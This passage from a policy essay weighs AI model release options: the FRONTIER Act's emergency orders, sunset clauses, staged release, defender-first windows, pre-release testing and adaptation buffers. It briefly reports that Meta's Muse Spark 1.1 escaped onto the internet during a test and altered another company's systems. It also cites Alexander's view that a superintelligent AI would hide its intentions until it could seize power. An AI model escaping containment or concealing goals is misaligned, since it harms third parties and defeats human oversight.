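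The drafters tried to make these orders temporary. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would lapse after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to rescind it once the developer met them or the danger passed. A developer could apply for rescission and get an answer within 14 days.

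But the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals, and the person who issued an order decides whether to renew it. An order also could do little about a model whose weights were already public. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them, which would not seem to include an unconnected person who had already downloaded a copy.

The bill treats state governments differently. It would forbid them to adopt or enforce laws that impose new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. This pre-emption of state law has no end date. Rep. Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the kind the clause targets. In an earlier draft, released in June, both the audit duties and the freeze on state laws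 would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes "Three years is a lifetime in AI" from Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who thought even that freeze was too long.

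Federal pre-emption restricts state governments rather than AI tools, but it is also hard to undo. It could also reduce what people learn, because they can compare results when one state requires audits and its neighbour does not. Supporters reply that developers need one set of rules. Representative Scott Peters, in a statement from Representative Obernolte's office, praised the bill's "clear, uniform" standards and contrasted them with a fifty-state patchwork.

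thezvi objects that if the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security chose not to enforce the law, nobody else could, since the states would have lost their powers permanently. This is somewhat too strong. The US Attorney General could sue developers for breaking many of the bill's rules, and so could state attorneys general who had opted in. However, the states would opt in through procedures that the Under Secretary may write but does not have to, and the minimum standards for developers' safety plans would also come from the Under Secretary. An unwilling official could therefore weaken enforcement a good deal.

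The bill would make it easier to narrow the law's coverage than to widen it. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that decide which developers the law covers, but could not lower them. If better methods let developers train dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to them.

The bill may change substantially before anyone votes on it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won control of both chambers in the midterm elections. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according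 to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

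### Do sunset clauses, narrow mandates and courts keep powers reversible?

Supporters of restriction can answer that good drafting solves most of these problems. The usual device is a sunset clause, which ends a law or a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. This shifts the burden of proof to those who want to keep the restriction.

Some sunset clauses have worked as intended. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Others have led to routine renewals. After bombings in Birmingham killed 21 people in November 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days and set it to expire after six months. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it for about 25 years, then replaced it with the permanent Terrorism Act 2000.

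The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 falls somewhere in between. Congress set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two, section 215, let investigators demand business records, and the National Security Agency secretly used it to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, when the section was due to expire. Congress let the section itself lapse in March 2020. The deadline gave opponents an opportunity, but they could make little use of it until they knew what the government was doing.

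Whether a power lapses depends a good deal on who can renew it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it in 2025. The FRONTIER Act also leaves renewal to the executive, though it requires a new written finding each time and allows a court to review it. Orders would be more likely to end if extending them beyond, say, six months required a vote of Congress.

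Restrictions may also outlast the law that authorized them. The main American export control statute expired in August 2001, but presidents used emergency powers to keep its regulations in force until Congress passed a new law in 2018, with no expiry date. That law was the basis for the AI Diffusion Rule. A sunset clause may therefore not end a restriction if the government can use other powers to maintain it.

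Sunset clauses can also end restrictions that people still need. Suppose a clause raises r from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, which adds 9.6 to the value of waiting. If the clause also gives the restriction on a harmful tool a probability m of lapsing, it adds 20m in expected harm, so it is worth having only if m is below 0.48. The weapons ban shows that losing a needed restriction is a real possibility, since its supporters thought it was saving lives when it lapsed.

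Narrow mandates are another safeguard, and the U.S. House bill has an unusually strong one. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done when it forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. But officials could still use them if they cited a different concern, such as a foreign government's access to the model.

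Courts are a weaker check on short orders than on long ones. Under the bill, a developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing on a provisional order, but courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. An order as short as the Fable 5 suspension could therefore end before a judge considered whether the evidence supported it. Once an order became final, a court could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but judges would probably defer to the Secretary on technical questions about what a model can do.

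Winning in court doesn't always end a restriction either. The Drug Enforcement Administration put MDMA in Schedule I in 1985 as an emergency measure. Its administrative law judge heard evidence from psychiatrists and recommended the less restrictive Schedule III, but the agency's head chose Schedule I. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that he had used the wrong test for accepted medical use and set his decision aside. Within months, the agency gave new reasons and put MDMA back in Schedule I.

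## Which release policies keep more choices open than a ban or full release?

A ban may outlast its purpose, and nobody can recall published weights, so anyone who takes the irreversibility argument seriously has reason to avoid both a ban and full release. The argument supports policies that keep later choices open and help people learn. Often that means letting some people use a tool in some ways while others study it.

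Suppose the developer in the numerical example offers hosted access during the delay, which gives users 4 of the 5 in immediate benefits. Users then lose 1 in benefits instead of 5, so the delay is worthwhile if q, the chance of learning the truth, is above 0.05 rather than 0.25. But some people may misuse the hosted version before the provider stops them. If a harmful tool would do 5 in damage this way, the threshold for q rises to 0.1.

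### Staged release

OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2 in 2019, from smallest to largest: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media.

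OpenAI watched online forums between stages. It found people discussing misuse but no evidence that they were carrying it out, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. It also gave four universities early access to the larger versions under a legal agreement. Researchers at Cornell found that readers judged selected fake news stories credible about 66% of the time when the 355-million version had written them, and about 75% of the time for each of the two larger versions, close to the score for real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up study found that going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. So before the last stage, OpenAI had some evidence that the largest version would add relatively little.

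This was dependent learning in small steps. People learned from each release, and OpenAI could still hold back the next one, though it could not recall the last. The method relies on a small model being a good guide to a larger one, so it would give little warning of an ability that appears only in the largest model. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not easily observe intelligence services or sophisticated criminals.

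OpenAI also could not stop others from building the same thing. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, made his own copy and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

A developer can sometimes give defenders what they need without releasing the whole tool. Critics argued that withholding the largest GPT-2 held back defenders. Zellers and colleagues, who had trained similar models to write fake news, found that their largest one could detect such text with 92% accuracy, and concluded that developers should release large models to help people defend themselves. OpenAI replied that release also enables misuse and that detectors make mistakes. It had built its own best detector, which identified text from the largest GPT-2 about 95% of the time, on a different kind of model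 that can't write text. It had also published samples from all four sizes of GPT-2 in May, so outsiders could train detectors before they had the largest model's weights.

Developers can also stage a release by offering a hosted model first and publishing the weights later. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image model Stable Diffusion, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. The paper estimates that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or even years. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 11 days after opening hosted access. Eleven days may be enough to find serious faults in a model, but it is too short to study how people misuse it.

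Whoever chooses the early users also influences what people learn. An outside auditor who depends on the developer for access may hesitate to publish embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Such a board would also partly address the complaint that AI companies decide which security firms succeed.

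### A head start for defenders

Suppose a defender-first window lasts for a time τ (tau). It is useful only if the selected defenders finish putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. Let μ (mu) be the yearly rate at which defenders do this, and λ the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. Commey shows that the probability of success is

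μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that somebody wins before the window closes.

| Average time to deploy protection | Average time to find a substitute | Three-month window | One-year window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 42% | 70% | 72% |
| 5 months | 4 months | 34% | 45% | 45% |
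| 24 months | 3 months | 8% | 11% | 11% |
| 12 months | 3 months | 14% | 20% | 20% |

The first row uses Commey's baseline rates. The second assumes that adversaries wait four months for a substitute, the shorter of AISI's estimates of how far open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. The third is Commey's example of a window that looks generous but achieves little. If adversaries find substitutes in three months on average, a one-year window has only a 0.11 probability of success, and making it longer hardly helps. Deploying protection twice as fast, as in the last row, nearly doubles that probability.

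Funding maintainers may therefore do more good than adding months. Commey recommends tying the window to results, such as tested patches and help for organisations that could not install them alone. But a window that closes only when the work is finished may never close, especially if the people doing the work enjoy exclusive access. A developer could avoid this by also setting a deadline.

Until the window closes, the developer can cancel the public release if early users discover something alarming. Commey's formula leaves out this benefit, but it also leaves out leaks by the selected defenders and patches that don't work. He suggests several events that should reopen a release decision, including new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, and a failure to deliver promised protections.

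### Testing before release

Testing lets people learn about a model while its developer can still withhold it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme that can give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. White House officials briefed AI companies on the details on 4 August. The programme covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites American media. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that open models are exempt, and The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that this includes Chinese ones. Xinhua adds that an exempt model might still be reviewed later if its abilities jumped.

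The irreversibility argument suggests the opposite priority, with testing worth most for models whose weights will be published, which the American programme leaves out. In the earlier comparison, releasing a hosted model immediately had an expected value of 24 if the provider would withdraw a harmful model after a quarter of the damage. A test that revealed whether the model was harmful, but delayed its release at a loss of 5, would leave the expected value at 24. For published weights, the same test would raise it from 9 to 24.

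The administration had other reasons for the exemption. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said it wanted to support American open models, and that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. A voluntary programme could hardly have compelled a Chinese company to take part anyway.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wants Congress to require testing of both open and closed models and to ban those that fail. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt it from testing.

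One objection is that users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so the version that passes a test isn't the one criminals will use. MacCarthy answers that people can get around the safeguards on closed models too, which is true but does not make the test informative. A better answer is to test what the model can do after someone modifies it to cause harm. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Users have since published hundreds of copies without safeguards, as OpenAI had assumed in its test. But OpenAI judged its own model by its own standards, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without presenting comparable tests.

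The other objection is that a ban on a model that fails testing would only stop law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which American law can reach. A ban would drive the model underground, where ordinary users would not bother to look. This would probably deter many opportunistic attackers but few sophisticated ones. MacCarthy concedes that foreign companies and data centres are the main gap in a ban, and hopes to close it by cooperating with China. He thinks the United States would have more leverage if companies had to pass American tests to sell there.

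Washington has so far relied on other measures. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October 2026 the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist but was restricting its own purchases of their models. The November rule on Chinese companies' use of rented chips applies only above a set amount of computing power (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). It may slow the training of future models but does not affect weights that are already public.

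The European Union's Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, recommends testing and other safety measures before release for all general-purpose models, including open ones. China requires security assessments for some public AI services, but Commey points out that these rules give it no power to recall copies held abroad.

### Tiers and schedules

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations propose that a model's degree of openness depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would stay open. A model that crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science would go only to credentialed researchers, much as the UK Biobank, a medical database, admits only approved users. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights.

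These tiers differ in how reversible they are. The operator of a sandbox can close it at any time. A researcher who downloads the weights can leak them, as somebody did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and one leak is enough to make the release irreversible. Verified downloads therefore make sense for models whose release would be regrettable but not disastrous. For more dangerous models, a sandbox is safer, although researchers learn less if they can't modify the model.

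The thresholds also have to apply to every developer. Özcan and colleagues observe that in 2025 Anthropic warned its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. They want national AI safety institutes to agree on common tests. Until that happens, a developer who follows the tiers may lose users to one who doesn't.

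Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes requiring any company that uses this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The main aim is to win users back from Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

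A schedule also helps with the worry that restrictions never end, because the company would have promised in advance to release the model and would risk losing its legal protection if it broke the promise. That should raise r, the chance that a restriction ends once people learn that it was needless. Publishing a model some months after rivals have matched it also adds little risk. But a scheduled release is as permanent as any other, and evaluators may feel pressure to pass a model because its release date has arrived. The Manhattan Institute concedes that the models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property, which leaves a narrow range to choose from.

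### Toner's adaptation buffers

All these policies provide extra time, so their value depends on how people use it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes this her central argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but once one developer reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Within a couple of years, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip. A government that tried to keep a given ability from everyone indefinitely would have to police smaller and smaller computers, with less and less success.

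Toner proposes treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer". It begins when experts can clearly forecast a dangerous ability and ends when that ability becomes widely available. Governments can lengthen it by forecasting earlier or by slowing the spread. She supports limited measures to slow the spread, such as holding back open releases for a while, but opposes trying to slow it forever.

During the buffer, Toner would have governments help operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security, and plan how to recover from large cyberattacks. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

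In the release example, such measures reduce the loss from a harmful tool. If they cut that loss from 100 to 25, no research could justify delaying the release any longer. They also help against stolen tools and tools that a rival publishes, which no restriction on a single developer can do. Much of the spending would be useful even without an AI attack, because it also protects against ordinary hackers and natural epidemics.

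Toner admits the buffer may be too short. AI may improve faster than hospitals can replace their computers, or somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help a novice create a known pathogen. She doesn't extend the argument to the danger of losing control of AI systems, because people have little experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

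### Should governments wait for a first disaster?

The blogger Scott Alexander recommends the opposite timing. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he argues that people refuse to take precautions against a coming disaster but react strongly after it strikes. Campaigners should therefore seek restrictions in advance only when waiting for the "first foreshock", a small early disaster, would be too late. He thinks it would be too late with a superintelligent AI that intends to seize power, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

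Alexander does not think it is true of criminals using open models. He expects that if hacking became much worse, some companies would lose billions of dollars and the government would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. He also expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective. The first attack might kill two people instead of one, and he thinks that would be enough to provoke a ban. The main counterargument, which he raises himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare that nobody may attempt it in the interval. He replies that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm the government.

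We can test his rule in the example. Let g be the share of a harmful tool's damage that people prevent by reacting to the first sign of trouble. Releasing now is worth 9 + 20g and waiting is worth 4 + 20q, so release is better when g is above q − 0.25. If tests were certain to reveal the truth, release would be better only if the reaction prevented more than 75% of the damage. If q were 0.4, the threshold would fall to 15%. Alexander's advice is therefore more persuasive when tests are poor and the reaction is effective.

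A ban passed after the first disaster can't remove the model that caused it, or any other open model published by then. Khawam (2026) similarly concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at certain chokepoints once developers have lost control of the weights. For models already public, protection has to come from patches, vaccines and arrests. The ban would help only with later models whose developers were subject to it.

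The gradual rise Alexander describes, from twice to a thousand times as effective, gives a useful warning only if attacks follow soon after the abilities that make them possible. Suppose a group spends a year preparing an attack with an open model. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, then by the time of the attack anyone could download a model as good as the best closed model available five to eight months after the group started. Users may also have improved the older models by then.

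He may also be too confident about the reaction. He cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of the pattern, but a few weeks later the White House confirmed that its testing programme would be voluntary and would exempt open models. This is weak evidence against him, because the attack did limited damage and OpenAI's closed models carried it out. A larger disaster might well produce a ban, but legislators who act in a panic may write a law that is hard to undo, as the British Parliament did after the Birmingham bombings.

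Supporters of open models have their own reason to want modest tests now. Özcan and colleagues warn that a single serious misuse could end openness. If they and Alexander are right about how governments behave, such tests could protect open release from a much stricter law later.

### Who has to prove what?

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, thinks that governments should allow publication by default. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026) he proposes that a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the answer to two questions is yes:

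- Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people already have?
- Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, and not merely move it to another country or another way of getting the model?

He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes fraud and ordinary abuse. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model met this standard, though he believed one eventually would. Responsibility for lesser dangers would fall to whoever could prevent them. For example, a company that builds a product on an open model would decide what data the model can reach and which actions need human approval.

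The first question is about marginal risk and the second is about substitutes, so the test covers two of the weakest points in the irreversibility argument. Buytaert also accepts the argument's main premise. He calls publication "effectively irreversible" and says it could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control.

His test differs from the tiers that Özcan and colleagues propose mainly when the evidence is unclear. He would then allow the release, whereas they would open a model only on credible evidence that people can manage its risks. In the example, releasing the tool is better than withholding it forever when the loss is 100, so it is reasonable to make whoever wants to restrict it prove the danger. Withholding it forever is better if the loss is above 145, and the burden of proof then belongs on the developer.

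This is awkward for Buytaert, because he applies his test only to mass-casualty harm, where the loss is most likely to exceed 145. A one-in-five chance that a model would help someone start an epidemic isn't clear evidence that it would, but few people would publish the model at those odds. Requiring clear evidence makes more sense for smaller harms, but he would never block a release because of them.

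The burden of proof also matters less than whether anyone has to collect the evidence. If open models are exempt from testing, a government may never have clear evidence about them, and a rule that requires such evidence will nearly always favour release. Buytaert does hold developers responsible for testing their models, but his rule would be much stronger if outside tests were also mandatory. A government could also require more evidence the longer a restriction lasts, so that a plausible worry would justify a month of testing but only a demonstrated danger would justify a year's delay.

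### Software flaws and pathogens

The best policy may differ between cyber tools and biological ones, because people can repair software quickly and often. A defender-first window suits a tool that finds software flaws, since defenders can use it to find and fix them. Criminals attack computers every day, so a staged release or a hosted trial will probably reveal some misuse early, while patches can still prevent much of the damage. This makes both q and g fairly high. A delay of a few months, with a fixed end date and money for patching, would often be enough.

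With biological tools, defenders are slower and warnings are rarer. If protection took five years on average and adversaries needed four months to find a substitute, a one-year window would have a 6% chance of success under Commey's formula. Alexander notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero. That record is reassuring about the past, but it also means that months without an attack would be little evidence of a new model's safety. Hosted access for vetted scientists keeps more choices open here than any plan that ends automatically in publication.

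Tests are also harder to interpret in biology. Özcan and colleagues compare reports from the US National Academies of Sciences and the RAND Corporation. Both organisations found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise, but their reports conveyed very different degrees of urgency. The National Academies mainly examined specialised design tools, while RAND examined general language models. A developer who consulted only one report might set a very different threshold for release depending on which one it was.

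Some biological defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, don't need years of work. Screening would obstruct an attacker who needed to buy the DNA, whichever model had provided the instructions. But a cyber tool that attacks industrial controllers nobody can update, or hospital equipment that takes years to replace, leaves defenders in much the same position as a new pathogen does, so its developer should be just as reluctant to publish it.
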